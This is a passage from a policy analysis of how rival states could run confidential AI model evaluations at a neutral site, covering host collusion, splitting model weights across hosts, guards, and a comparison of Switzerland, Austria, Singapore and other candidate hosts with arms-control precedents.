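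When B worries about a false pass for A, B is in the position of the owner, the host is the supervisor and A is the worker. A and B swap roles when A worries about a false fail. A fixed hosting fee is sensible but won't stop A from secretly rewarding the host. B also needs independent evidence of whether the result is correct, which a repeat test elsewhere would provide.

Tirole also argues that long relationships help people sustain secret bargains, because each can return the other's favours later. This favours temporary sites and staff who move on after a year or two. It also favours fixed rules over personal judgement, since a supervisor with no discretion has little to offer a rival. The drawback of replacing staff so often is that new staff are worse at noticing when something is odd.

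The host could collude with one rival without filing a false report. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) distinguishes an agreement to misreport what the supervisor finds from an agreement, made beforehand, not to look. For example, a host could call its police away from the back gate for an hour while A's technicians climb in, and the police records would all still be true. Bac and Kucuksenel find that the owner can ignore this second kind of agreement if monitoring is likely to yield information with little effort. The rivals' own cameras meet this condition, so the perimeter should have them even where the host already has guards.

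### Three hosts instead of one

If one host might collude, the rivals could run the same test in three countries and accept the majority verdict. The following numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real probabilities.

Suppose each host has a 10% chance of colluding with B, independently of the others. B needs two of the three to turn a pass into a fail. The chance that exactly two collude is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three do is 0.001. B's total chance of changing the result is therefore 0.028, much lower than the 0.10 with a single host.

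B needs only one dishonest host to steal A's weights, because each of the three hosts has a full copy. If each host is independently honest with probability 0.9, the chance that all three are honest is 0.9³ = 0.729, so the chance of a leak is 0.271.

The three hosts may not be independent, however. One ally might pressure all three, or their chips might all have the same hidden flaw. Crypto AG was a shared cause of this kind, because one company weakened the encryption of many governments at once. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a shared cause makes all three hosts collude. To keep each host's total chance of colluding at 10%, its chance of colluding for its own reasons has to fall to about 5.3%. The results then change as follows.

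| Arrangement | False verdict, independent hosts | Weights leak, independent hosts | False verdict, shared cause | Weights leak, shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One host | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Three hosts with full copies | 0.028 | 0.271 | 0.058 | 0.192 |

The shared cause doubles the risk to the verdict. It lowers the risk of a leak, because dishonest hosts now tend to appear together and a second theft of the same weights does no further harm. With or without a shared cause, giving copies to several hosts makes the verdict more reliable but the weights more likely to leak. If the hosts favour A, B's tasks are also more likely to leak.

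If a pass required all three hosts to agree, a single host colluding with B could block A's model. The probability of at least one such host is 0.271 in the independent case, so A would be very unlikely to accept that rule. A majority rule treats both rivals alike, and a split result could lead to another test.

### How chemical and nuclear inspectors use several laboratories

Inspectors of chemical and nuclear sites already rely on duplicate samples. The OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, has designated laboratories in many member states, including Switzerland and Singapore. These laboratories must keep passing proficiency tests, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires at least two of them to analyse any sample that leaves the inspected site. The OPCW also sends control samples whose content it already knows. These give it the independent evidence of the truth that Tirole's owner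 needs, because a laboratory that invents a result risks contradicting a known answer.

The IAEA hides the origin of its environmental samples from the laboratories that analyse them. Its inspectors wipe surfaces in nuclear plants with cotton cloths to pick up tiny particles of uranium or plutonium. The agency's own laboratory at Seibersdorf screens the samples, and laboratories in several states, including the United States and Russia, analyse them further. The samples are labelled with code numbers, so a laboratory that wanted to help one country wouldn't know which samples to falsify.

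An AI site could borrow both methods. The rivals could add a few models with known results to the real ones, and a sealed machine could shuffle the order. That would work against a host that can only interfere with results from outside the machine, but not against one that had broken into it and could see which model was which.

A 2018 case shows a benefit and a risk of using several laboratories. After the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal was poisoned in Salisbury, OPCW inspectors collected samples in England. According to the British government, four laboratories analysed them and reached the same conclusion, which made the finding hard to dismiss. Two days after the OPCW published its summary, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, quoted what he described as confidential results from the Swiss laboratory at Spiez and argued that they pointed to a different chemical, BZ. The OPCW replied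 that a precursor of BZ had been in a control sample. The finding stood, but confidential information had apparently reached Moscow. It is not publicly known whether someone at a laboratory leaked it or Russian intelligence stole it.

That leak did limited harm because a chemical sample isn't very valuable to a thief. Four full copies of a leading AI model would be a much greater risk.

### Splitting the weights

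A cryptographic technique called secret-splitting lets A use several hosts without giving any of them the model. It turns a file into shares that are meaningless on their own. Suppose one weight is 7 and all arithmetic keeps only the last digit. A picks two random digits, say 4 and 9, and gives one to each of the first two hosts. The third host gets 4, because 4 + 9 + 4 = 17, which ends in 7. Each host sees only a random digit, and even two hosts together learn nothing about the weight, since the missing digit could be anything.

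With this method, B would have to corrupt all three hosts to get the weights. In the example above, the chance of a leak falls from 0.271 to 0.001. In other schemes, any two of the three shares are enough, so losing one host doesn't destroy the file, but the chance of a leak is 0.028. With the shared cause, the chance is 0.050 if all three shares are needed and 0.058 if two are enough, because adding shares doesn't protect against something that corrupts every host at once. It would therefore be worth choosing hosts with different allies and suppliers, even if each was a little less reliable.

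Shares are easy to store. Each is as large as the original file, so a trillion-weight model that takes up one terabyte needs three terabytes. Running the model is harder because the hosts have to calculate with the weights without ever putting them together. Each host can add its shares by itself, but the hosts generally have to exchange messages to multiply two split numbers, and running a language model takes an enormous number of multiplications. It also requires functions that are awkward to compute from shares.

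PUMA, a three-party system of this kind that Dong and colleagues described in 2023, took about five minutes to produce one token, roughly a short word, from a model with seven billion weights. An ordinary AI chip produces dozens of tokens a second from such a model. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a trillion-weight model would take about 12 hours per token. A test in which the model writes a million tokens while trying to break into control software would take more than 1,300 years. A thousandfold speedup would cut that to about 16 months, which is still too slow for a model that A wants to deploy.

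PUMA also assumes that the three parties follow the procedure, even if they try to see the confidential data. If a host might falsify the result, the evaluation needs a stricter version that detects cheating, which adds more overhead. The hosts need a fast connection to one another, so none of the sites could have an air gap.

Two compromises would add less overhead than full secret-splitting. The three hosts could hold shares only for storage and transport, and send them to one sealed machine for each test. This adds almost no overhead and protects the weights for most of the year, but during the test one host has the whole model within reach. Alternatively, each host could run a third of the model's layers and pass the intermediate results on. This is nearly as fast as running the model normally, apart from the delays between countries, but every host can read its third of the model, and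 any of them could spoil the verdict. For the next few years, one well-guarded machine seems more realistic than full secret-splitting.

### Chips from both rivals

A and B could each supply part of the hardware, so that neither has to rely only on the other's chips. How much this helps depends on the arrangement. Suppose each supplier's machine has an independent 10% chance of containing a back door that the host can use. If both machines run the whole test and the verdict counts only when they agree, forcing a false verdict requires a back door in both, which has a 1% chance. But as with the three hosts, the risk of a leak rises, here to 19%, because each machine holds the full weights and a back door in either one could expose them.

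To keep the data secret, the devices should be connected in a chain. A's device encrypts everything that leaves the test machine and B's device encrypts it again, so a thief who taps the cable outside would have to break both layers of encryption. The test machine remains a single point of failure. Chips from different makers round numbers slightly differently, so a model close to the threshold might pass on one chip and fail on another. The states would have to agree on a margin around the threshold and repeat the test when a result falls within it.

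The Crypto AG case supports the idea that each side should check equipment itself. As far as the Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation could establish, the company never sold weak machines to the Swiss authorities, who could inspect the devices and influence their design. The delegation wanted the government to stop buying encryption from abroad. The Bundesrat answered that this was only partly possible, since almost all software contains encryption and only one Swiss-controlled company still offered it. Two rivals that insisted on domestic chips would face the same difficulty if one of them couldn't make chips good enough for the test.

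### Choosing the site at random

The rivals could prepare three sites and choose one by lot shortly before each test. So that neither can steer the draw alone, each picks 0, 1 or 2, appends some random characters and sends the other a cryptographic commitment. Without the random characters, the other side could work out the number by trying all three. Both then reveal their numbers and add them, and the remainder after dividing the sum by three selects the site.

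Choosing among three hosts by lottery makes collusion less rewarding. A host that bribes staff and hides equipment gets only a third of the tests but risks exposure all year. In the model, G falls while d and L stay roughly the same. An outside state that wanted to be sure of compromising a particular test would have to corrupt three hosts instead of one. The lottery doesn't make a single test safer on average, because if each host has a 10% chance of being dishonest, so does a site chosen at random.

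The effect weakens if the host is willing to wait, because after ten tests there is only about a 2% chance that a given site has never been used. The rivals would also have to inspect and guard three buildings continuously, with two usually empty. That is probably too expensive for a few tests a year, although two sites might be affordable if the second also served as a spare.

### Guards from both rivals

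The most direct protection against a host that colludes with one rival is to post guards from both A and B at every door. If only the host's police guard the site and the host colludes with A, B has nobody there to stop A's people from entering. With B's own guard at every door, nobody can enter unnoticed unless that guard is absent, asleep or corrupt.

The rules must assume that two of the three parties may work together. If the host and A could outvote B's guard, the guard would be useless. Each guard should therefore be able to refuse entry and trigger the wipe without the others' consent, and the alarm should go straight to that guard's government. False alarms would be a nuisance, but less serious than a stolen model.

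Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and people take holidays. Three posts would need about 15 guards from each rival, some of whom would certainly work for their country's intelligence service. The guards should stay outside the server room except when a guard from each rival is escorting someone, and A's guards should have no contact with B's couriers.

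The guards don't need weapons, and the host might object to armed foreigners on its soil. Even armed guards couldn't defeat the host's army. Their job is to prevent the host from colluding without B's knowledge, or at least to make collusion much more likely to be discovered, and an unarmed guard with a reliable alarm can do that nearly as well as an armed one. The host could still make it hard to keep guards at the site by delaying their visas or making housing difficult to find. If a guard is missing, B should stop the test until a replacement arrives, as it would for a missing inspector.

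## How do Switzerland, Austria and Singapore compare?

Guards and cameras limit what a host can do, but the rivals still have to agree on a country. People often call Switzerland, Austria and Singapore neutral, but "neutral" can mean a legal status, a foreign policy or a reputation for fairness.

### Neutrality, non-alignment and acceptability

Legal neutrality is a duty to stay out of other states' wars. In *Neutrality* (2026), the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs traces the rules of neutrality to the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state may not fight, give either side military support or let either side use its territory. It must treat both sides alike on private arms exports, and the warring states must respect its territory. A permanently neutral state accepts these duties for every future war, so it can't join a military alliance even in peacetime.

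The neutrality rules apply only during wars between states, so they would do little for an AI site in peacetime and don't clearly stop a neutral state from spying on its guests then. Rodriguez argues in *Operation RUBICON* that Switzerland must stay out of schemes like Crypto AG to preserve its neutrality, but the Swiss intelligence service took part in that one for years.

If A and B went to war with each other, the host might even feel obliged by the same rules to close the building, because testing a military model could count as letting both sides use neutral territory. The host-country agreement should let the host suspend tests in that case, but only after both rivals have wiped their machines.

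Non-alignment is a policy of joining neither camp. No treaty enforces it, and a new government can drop it without changing any law.

The site needs a host that both rivals accept, and legal neutrality is neither necessary nor sufficient for that. In 2025 American and Chinese trade negotiators met in Geneva, London, Stockholm, Madrid and Kuala Lumpur. Britain, Sweden and Spain belong to NATO, so Beijing evidently doesn't insist on neutrality for a few days of talks. It would probably be stricter about a building that held a Chinese company's model weights.

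Each rival can veto a host country, so a host's chances depend most on the rival less likely to accept it. Suppose one host has a 90% chance of satisfying the United States and a 30% chance of satisfying China, while another has a 60% chance with each. If the two decisions are independent, the chance that both rivals accept is 27% for the first host and 36% for the second, although the average for each host is 60%.

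### Where the three states stand

Switzerland has the oldest claim to neutrality of the three. Its constitution has mentioned neutrality since 1848, as a means of protecting the country rather than as an end in itself. The foreign ministry distinguishes the law of neutrality from the policy of neutrality, which covers everything else the government does to make its neutrality credible. Economic sanctions fall under the policy, so the government has a lot of freedom in deciding on them. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *Neutrality Initiative*, Switzerland largely adopted the EU's sanctions after Russia attacked Ukraine.

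Austria became neutral in 1955. The Soviet Union agreed to end its part of the Allied occupation after Austrian leaders promised Swiss-style neutrality, and parliament passed a constitutional law that October. The law bars Austria from joining military alliances or hosting foreign military bases. If A and B posted soldiers at a neutral site, opponents could call it a foreign base, so unarmed civilian guards would be safer.

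Austria has belonged to the EU since 1995, and its constitution allows it to take part in EU sanctions. The EU treaty obliges members to help one another against an armed attack but makes an allowance for neutral ones.

Singapore has no neutral status. It joined the Non-Aligned Movement in 1970 and tries to keep good relations with both the United States and China. American forces use its bases under a 1990 agreement, which the two governments renewed in 2019 to run until 2035. A month later, Singapore signed an expanded defence agreement with China, which covers exchanges and exercises but not bases.

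| | Switzerland | Austria | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Permanently neutral, outside the EU and NATO | Permanently neutral since 1955, in the EU since 1995 | Non-aligned since 1970, with no neutral status |
| Defence ties to the US | Signed for 36 F-35 fighters in 2022 | Partnership with the Vermont National Guard since 2022 | US forces use its bases until at least 2035 |
| Intelligence ties to the US | Cooperation over Crypto AG, exposed in 2020 | NSA partner, according to a document published in 2014 | NSA partner, according to the same document |
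| Economic exposure to China | Free-trade agreement since 2014 | The EU sets its trade policy | China has been its largest trading partner since 2013 |
| Sanctions | Most EU sanctions on Russia since 2022, according to the Swiss Federal Council | All EU sanctions, including those of 2021 on Chinese officials | Its own limited sanctions on Russia since March 2022 |
| Experience as host | UN in Geneva; US-China trade talks in May 2025 | IAEA since 1957; CTBTO since 1997 | Trump-Kim summit in 2018; Shangri-La Dialogue since 2002 |
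| Power and space | Supercomputer in Lugano with over 10,000 AI chips since 2024 | Commercial data centres around Vienna; IAEA laboratories at Seibersdorf | At least 300 megawatts of new capacity planned in 2024, but scarce land |
| AI testing | Strong universities; fully open Apertus model since 2025 | Mostly through the EU's AI Office | National AI safety institute since 2024; led joint tests in 2025 |

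A document leaked by Edward Snowden and printed in Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014) lists Austria and Singapore among the foreign partners of the US National Security Agency. These partnerships may involve little more than occasional exchanges, and the list is more than a decade old. But China would have reason to suspect all three hosts of leaning towards American intelligence, whatever their legal status.

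Power is a minor constraint for the 320-chip site described earlier. Its 40 eight-chip servers would draw about 10 kilowatts each, for a total of 400 kilowatts, or roughly half a megawatt with cooling. Even Singapore, which paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used so much electricity and land, could fit about 600 such sites into the 300 megawatts of data-centre capacity it announced in 2024. A site that repeated large training runs would need far more power.

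Space around a site matters mainly because it makes eavesdropping harder. Neighbouring buildings are close almost everywhere in Singapore, whereas Seibersdorf in Austria is in open country. In Switzerland, companies have turned old army bunkers into data centres. The rock blocks radio signals well, but inspectors would have to search tunnels that the Swiss army built.

Each rival can also put economic pressure on a host. In August 2025 the United States imposed a 39% tariff on Swiss goods, then agreed in November to cut it to 15% after Swiss companies promised large investments in America. China has used its leverage over Singapore more quietly. In November 2016 customs officers in Hong Kong seized nine of Singapore's armoured vehicles on their way home from an exercise in Taiwan, and kept them for two months.

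Austria is better protected against tariffs because the EU negotiates trade for all its members. But EU membership also requires Austria to apply EU sanctions, including any the EU might impose on one of the rivals.

### Sanctions on Russia and the dispute over Swiss neutrality

Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia four days after the invasion of February 2022, and its government considers this compatible with neutrality. In *Bilateral relations Switzerland–Russia* (2026), the Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs presents the sanctions as part of a firm commitment to the UN Charter. Critics call sanctions a form of economic warfare, according to Swissinfo's *Do sanctions undermine Swiss neutrality?*. Swissinfo reports elsewhere that the government strictly enforces the Hague rule of equal treatment, while some legal experts hold that the UN Charter overrides the rule when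 one side is the aggressor.

The government's legal argument is reasonable, but it hasn't persuaded Moscow. When Switzerland agreed to let NATO open a liaison office in Geneva, the Russian foreign ministry told the state news agency TASS that this was further evidence of Switzerland's retreat from neutrality. An unnamed Russian source told TASS around May 2025 that Geneva "cannot be a venue now" for talks with Ukraine.

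Geneva nevertheless hosted talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States in February 2026. The Russian ambassador said that the delegation came for logistical reasons and that Switzerland "has lost its neutrality" (TASS, *Russia still views Switzerland as not neutral*). Russia evidently accepts Geneva as a venue when it is convenient. But model evaluations require more trust in the host than talks do, because diplomats can leave after a bad meeting, whereas a state that has sent weights to a site can't be sure of getting every copy back.

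A dissatisfied state can also use the location as leverage. Russia wants to move the long-running talks on the South Caucasus out of Geneva, and Minsk is under consideration. JAMnews quotes a Russian deputy foreign minister as saying that three of the five national delegations are in favour: Russia, Abkhazia and South Ossetia. An agreement on an AI site should specify how the rivals can move it, so that neither can delay a test by disputing the choice of country.

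On 27 September 2026, Swiss voters rejected the neutrality initiative by 70.15% to 29.85%. It would have barred Switzerland from cooperating with military alliances unless it faced an attack, and from sanctioning states at war without a UN decision. The Swiss People's Party was the only party to support it, and Moscow praised it, according to New Vision's *Swiss reject plan to toughen neutrality* (2026). Foreign minister Ignazio Cassis said Switzerland could continue to decide on sanctions case by case, as reported in Xinhua's *Swiss voters reject initiative to tighten constitutional neutrality* (2026).

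The result makes Switzerland slightly harder for China to rely on, because Switzerland can join Western sanctions on China in a war over Taiwan. Under the initiative, such sanctions would have needed approval from the UN Security Council, where China has a veto. The initiative would have made less difference in peacetime, because its ban covered only states at war.

Switzerland's past conduct towards China is more reassuring for Beijing. Switzerland did not adopt the sanctions that the EU imposed on Chinese officials in March 2021 over the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang, while Austria had to apply them. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, also reported the September vote without criticising Swiss neutrality, though a news report isn't an official position. A and B should still ask any host to exempt the site, its staff and its supplies from sanctions against either of them.

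### Austria's debate

Austria's foreign minister, Beate Meinl-Reisinger, told the German newspaper *Die Welt* in July 2025 that neutrality alone doesn't protect the country. She was open to debating NATO membership, though she saw no majority for joining. Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, responded with threats the next month. The FPÖ, which won the most votes in the 2024 election, wants stricter neutrality and opposes the sanctions on Russia.

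Austria's neutrality is unlikely to change suddenly, because amending the neutrality law requires a two-thirds majority in parliament and most Austrians support neutrality. Austria's actions in February 2023 are therefore better evidence of how it would behave as a host than the debate is. Russian members of parliament under EU sanctions wanted to attend a meeting in Vienna of the parliamentary assembly of the OSCE, a European security organisation. Austria gave them visas despite objections from many other delegations, citing its duties as host.

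That decision lost Austria some goodwill among its partners, so it is good evidence that Austria takes host-country agreements seriously. The United States, by contrast, refused visas to Palestinian officials who wanted to attend the United Nations in New York. But the Austrian case involved a meeting of an established organisation, and Austria might not take the same risk for a temporary site that two states held directly.

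### Singapore's AI testing and the diverted chips

Singapore has the most relevant technical experience. In April 2025 it brought together about 100 researchers and officials, including people from leading American companies and Chinese universities. They produced the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that May. It divides the research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring and controlling them after release. It argues that rivals can share some safety research because the results give little competitive advantage.

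Singapore's AI safety institute has also led joint testing exercises in an international network of such institutes. One in 2025 ran safety tests in ten languages, and another that year tested AI agents, including for leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity risks. The institute therefore has practical experience in getting institutes from different countries to run the same test and compare results. A neutral site would need that skill whenever a disputed test had to be repeated elsewhere.

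The exercises don't show that Singapore could run a confidential evaluation. The participants were friendly institutes with no need to hide their tests from one another, and China does not belong to the network. The *Consensus* did involve Chinese researchers, but agreeing on research topics is much easier than handing over a model.

According to CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026), the United States and China are increasingly focusing on Southeast Asia as they try to build AI partnerships. Singapore could use that interest to propose a joint exercise with public models, which would give American and Chinese testers a reason to work in the same room.

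Singapore's main difficulty is chips. In February 2025, prosecutors there charged three men with fraud for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers would end up. The servers, which may have contained restricted NVIDIA chips, went on to Malaysia, and ministers put the value of the transactions at about US$390 million. NVIDIA's accounts had already raised suspicion because the company billed 18% of its sales in its 2025 financial year to customers in Singapore. Most of this was ordinary accounting by multinational companies, and NVIDIA shipped less than 2% of its sales there.

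The prosecution counts in Singapore's favour because it shows that the authorities will act against smugglers. It evidently hasn't satisfied Washington, which now requires licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore. An American official who approved a shipment for a site that China could inspect would have to defend sending chips to a country already known for diversion.

### Switzerland's offer to host other states' data

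Switzerland has been the most open about wanting this kind of business. At Davos, State Secretary Fasel predicted that hosting digital embassies would be a competitive market, according to Digital Watch. He offered guests secure premises and access to both the AI model Apertus and a computing network with a centre in Lugano. States from Africa, Europe and Asia already take part in the network.

Apertus's developers have published its weights, training data and method, so both rivals can study it closely. At a neutral site, it could therefore serve as the harmless model used to check whether B has rigged its tasks. The states could also use Apertus to rehearse the whole procedure, since an outdated model is a poor target for espionage.

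The Swiss Federal Council also made "digital host state" one of its digital themes for 2026, with a plan to strengthen cybersecurity, data-centre security and cloud infrastructure for the international organisations in Geneva. This experience is directly relevant, although those organisations mainly want protection from outsiders and don't need to hide data from each other on the same machine.

Geneva will host the next global AI summit on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists prosperity for all and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI as the summit's two priorities. The government has put Fabiola Gianotti in charge. She led CERN, the international particle physics laboratory near Geneva, from 2016 to 2025. The main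 event should cost about CHF 6 million.

Neither priority mentions confidential tests between rivals, but the second could include a demonstration. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) reports on a roundtable whose participants thought Switzerland's strength was its role as a trusted convener rather than its scale. They wanted the summit to produce open, auditable infrastructure and tools that remain useful afterwards. A working evaluation of Apertus, with engineers from rival states inspecting the machine, would fit that description without putting anyone's secrets at risk.

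Switzerland can be a good host without leading the diplomacy. When American and Iranian negotiators held technical talks at the Bürgenstock resort near Lucerne, Pakistan and Qatar mediated, and a Swiss newspaper cited in Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today* described Switzerland's part as a supporting role. That role would suit a neutral evaluation site well, because the rivals want the host to supply a building and police protection and otherwise leave them alone.

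A good location can't make up for poor preparation, either. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, a former American official, calls the Biden administration's only AI dialogue with China, held in Geneva, "shambolic" because the two sides arrived with different expectations.

### What Washington and Beijing have indicated about venues

Neither the US nor China appears to have stated publicly which countries it would accept for AI tests. They haven't had to choose, because their official talks have moved between their own countries. The September talks took place in New York (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*), and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November.

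Two governments that are only comparing methods don't need a third country. The best available evidence of which countries China would consider is the two governments' choice of venues for trade talks. It suggests that China would at least consider Switzerland, Malaysia and several NATO members, but it doesn't show that China would accept any of them for a test that exposed a model's weights.

Interest in a permanent body could favour cities that already host one. The former White House official David Edelman told Brookings that participants at a UN conference in Geneva wanted an AI equivalent of the IAEA, but he doubted that international organisations could keep up with the technology. A small test site would have less trouble keeping up than a general regulator, because A and B would supply the tests and could replace them as models improved.

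### The Gulf states, Malaysia and Kazakhstan

The Gulf states have plenty of energy and money, and Qatar has experience as a mediator. The United Arab Emirates will host the AI summit after Geneva's, in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). It also has some expertise in AI risk. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026) describes a framework from the Emirati company G42 that calls for closer scrutiny as a model's abilities pass set thresholds.

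Qatar hosts the largest American air base in the Middle East, and the Emirates host American forces too. The terms expected for American chips in the Emirates could exclude Chinese inspectors. Drones have already struck data centres in the region. The Gulf is therefore less secure than Switzerland for an American-Chinese test, and probably less acceptable.

Malaysia is a stronger candidate politically. It is non-aligned, has no American base and hosted a round of the trade talks in October 2025. At Davos its digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promoted energy, water and quick approvals for data centres, but quick approvals would be little help to a site whose building takes months to inspect. Like Singapore, Malaysia has trouble with diverted chips, and since July 2025 it has required permits to export or transship advanced American chips. It could host rehearsals or a backup site, but it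 has less experience than Austria or Switzerland with treaty-protected organisations.

Kazakhstan has a good precedent for hosting such a site. Since 2019 it has stored up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium for the IAEA under a host-country agreement, as a reserve for states that can't buy reactor fuel on the market. The uranium belongs to the IAEA, and Kazakhstan guards the site. This arrangement resembles a neutral AI site more closely than a conference centre does, because the material is valuable and outsiders have to trust the host with it for years.

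However, Kazakhstan belongs to a military alliance led by Russia and shares a long border with China. The United States would probably fear that either neighbour could pressure the government or get people into the building. Uranium is also easier to account for than a model, since inspectors can weigh it and notice if some is missing.

### Which host suits which rivals

Switzerland looks like the best choice, by a small margin, for a test of valuable commercial models between the United States and China. It has a credible legal status, is outside the EU's sanctions system and doesn't face Singapore's special chip licences. Its weaknesses are its history of intelligence cooperation and its exposure to American tariffs. Austria would be the better host if Switzerland joined broad sanctions against China without exempting the site, or refused to ban joint spying operations against the site.

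Austria would already be the better choice if an established international organisation ran the site. Its headquarters agreements are the most fully developed, and its conduct over the OSCE visas suggests that it honours them under pressure. EU law is the main obstacle. If the EU agreed to exempt the site from its sanctions and evidence rules, Austria could be the better choice even for a new organisation. A serious move towards NATO would make Austria less acceptable to China.

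Singapore suits rehearsals with public models and joint work on testing methods, because it has the right experts and both China and the United States are already comfortable dealing with it. Its close military ties to the United States make it a poor place for China to send secret weights. If Washington withdrew the special licence requirement and both powers completed a few exercises there, Singapore could become a reasonable site for evaluating commercial models. Military models would still be a problem as long as American warships used its naval base.

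The ranking changes if the rivals are the United States and Russia. Russia has put all three countries on its list of "unfriendly" states because of their sanctions, so none has an advantage in reputation. Vienna seems the most workable, since Russia already sends officials and inspectors to organisations there, and an existing organisation to which both rivals belonged could provide the legal protection. A Gulf state might be easier for a single meeting (American and Russian officials met in Riyadh in February 2025), but an evaluation lasting months would be harder to protect there.

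For India and China, Singapore might be the best of the three. It trades heavily with both, and its military ties to the United States matter less when neither rival is American. The chips would still need American licences, and India might worry about China's economic influence in Singapore. Switzerland would become the safer choice if China again seized Singaporean property during a political dispute, because India would then have to consider what Singapore might concede to get it back.

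## Would sites on the rivals' own soil work better?

A neutral site brings a third government into a dispute between two. If states A and B, the Prover and the Verifier in the power-grid case, tested models on their own soil, each would only have to watch the other. A host could attack the site alone, secretly help A, or secretly help B, which adds three threats to the original two. It might also give in to pressure from a stronger state, or tire of the arrangement and withdraw.

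A would also find it harder to punish a host for theft than to punish B. If B steals A's model, A can try to steal B's in return, but most plausible hosts have no leading model to take. Sites on the rivals' own soil don't require a third country's parliament to approve a treaty. The history of arms control mostly supports using such sites, because rivals have usually inspected each other at home.

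### Who inspects and where

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties from 1959 to 2015, using a database of arms control agreements kept by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. The paper distinguishes between inspectors from the treaty's own parties, from an organisation that the treaty creates, and from an existing organisation. Bilateral treaties use the parties' own inspectors 95% of the time and an organisation's inspectors 4.9% of the time. Multilateral treaties use an organisation's inspectors 47.4% of the time.

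If each mechanism counts once, these percentages correspond to 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms and 18 of 38 multilateral ones. The sample is small, and mechanisms from the same treaty are hardly independent, but the gap is too wide to be chance. Mutual inspections are fairly easy for two states to organise but not for a hundred. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore recommend a new international inspectorate for a multilateral AI treaty, but an agreement between A and B is a different case.

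The dataset classifies inspectors by who sends them, not by where they work. Harack and colleagues propose that A and B send their own inspectors to a neutral site in a third country. The 95% figure is compatible with that arrangement, but it is evidence against leaving the inspections to the host.

Arms control negotiators also had little choice about where to put inspectors. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. They had to go to the factories because the factories could not be moved to a neutral country. Because an AI model is a file that can be moved, the absence of neutral sites from earlier treaties is weak evidence about whether they would work for AI.

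Votkinsk shows that a rival will tolerate a permanent foreign presence on its soil, and its thirty inspectors were twice the 15 guards that each side would need to supply for a site with three guard posts. But those inspectors mainly watched what came out of the gate. An AI site would need a lot of continuous electronic monitoring wherever it stood, and the parties' own inspectors have less experience with that. Andersson Sundén and colleagues find such monitoring eight to nine times as often where an organisation does the inspecting as where the parties do it themselves.

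### Two nuclear tests in 1988

The best precedent for working on each other's soil is the Joint Verification Experiment. The United States and the Soviet Union had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but hadn't ratified it because they disagreed about how to verify it. In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, they settled on an experiment to compare the two sides' ways of measuring an explosion.

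The Americans set off a bomb in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and the Soviets set off one at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, on 14 September. Teams from both countries measured both explosions on site. *JVE at Nevada Test Site*, the centre's photographic record, shows an American aircrew securing 130,000 pounds (about 59 tonnes) of equipment for the flight to the Soviet Union. The equipment was for CORRTEX, a method that estimates the size of an explosion from how fast the shock wave crushes a buried cable.

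After the second test, the White House called CORRTEX effective and nonintrusive and said the Soviet Union should now be able to accept its routine use (Reagan Library, 1988). The White House had preferred this method all along, so its praise is weak evidence. The treaty's ratification on 11 December 1990 is better evidence (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation). The experiment was one step in a longer renegotiation of the verification rules, which van der Vink and Paine (1993) date from 1982 to 1990 in *The Politics of Verification*. They conclude that the renegotiation also changed attitudes towards Soviet compliance.

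The experiment is a strong precedent for developing test methods together. A and B could run a similar one with a public AI model, first in A's laboratory and a month later in B's, with each team bringing its own equipment. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, also cite the experiment and consider verification research among the safer subjects for rivals to share. But they warn that one side could hide a back door in equipment that both develop.

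The experiment is a weaker precedent for confidential evaluation. The visitors only needed to measure the size of the explosion, which they could do without seeing the bomb's design. The explosion also destroyed the bomb, whereas a model can still be copied after the test.

### The neutral commission in Korea

The armistice that ended the fighting in Korea in July 1953 banned both sides from bringing in extra troops or weapons, and set up the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission to check compliance. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) describes how this arrangement failed within three years.

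The American-led United Nations Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the commission, while North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. The armistice counted a state as neutral if its troops hadn't fought in Korea, so two Soviet allies qualified. The commission had 20 inspection teams, each with two officers from each pair of countries. Ten teams sat at fixed ports of entry, five in the North and five in the South, and the other ten were supposed to go wherever someone reported a violation.

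North Korea allowed inspections at its ports only with two hours' notice and refused to show original documents. The results always matched its own reports. In November 1953, about 30 people inspected a railway station in the border town of Sinuiju and saw boxes of apples.

The mobile teams did little better. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for a search of an airfield where it believed the North was hiding jet fighters smuggled in after the armistice. The Polish and Czechoslovak members delayed the search, and when the team arrived it found no containers of aircraft. The base commander refused to show the Swiss member the flight log. The commission split two to two on what to report and had no way to break the tie.

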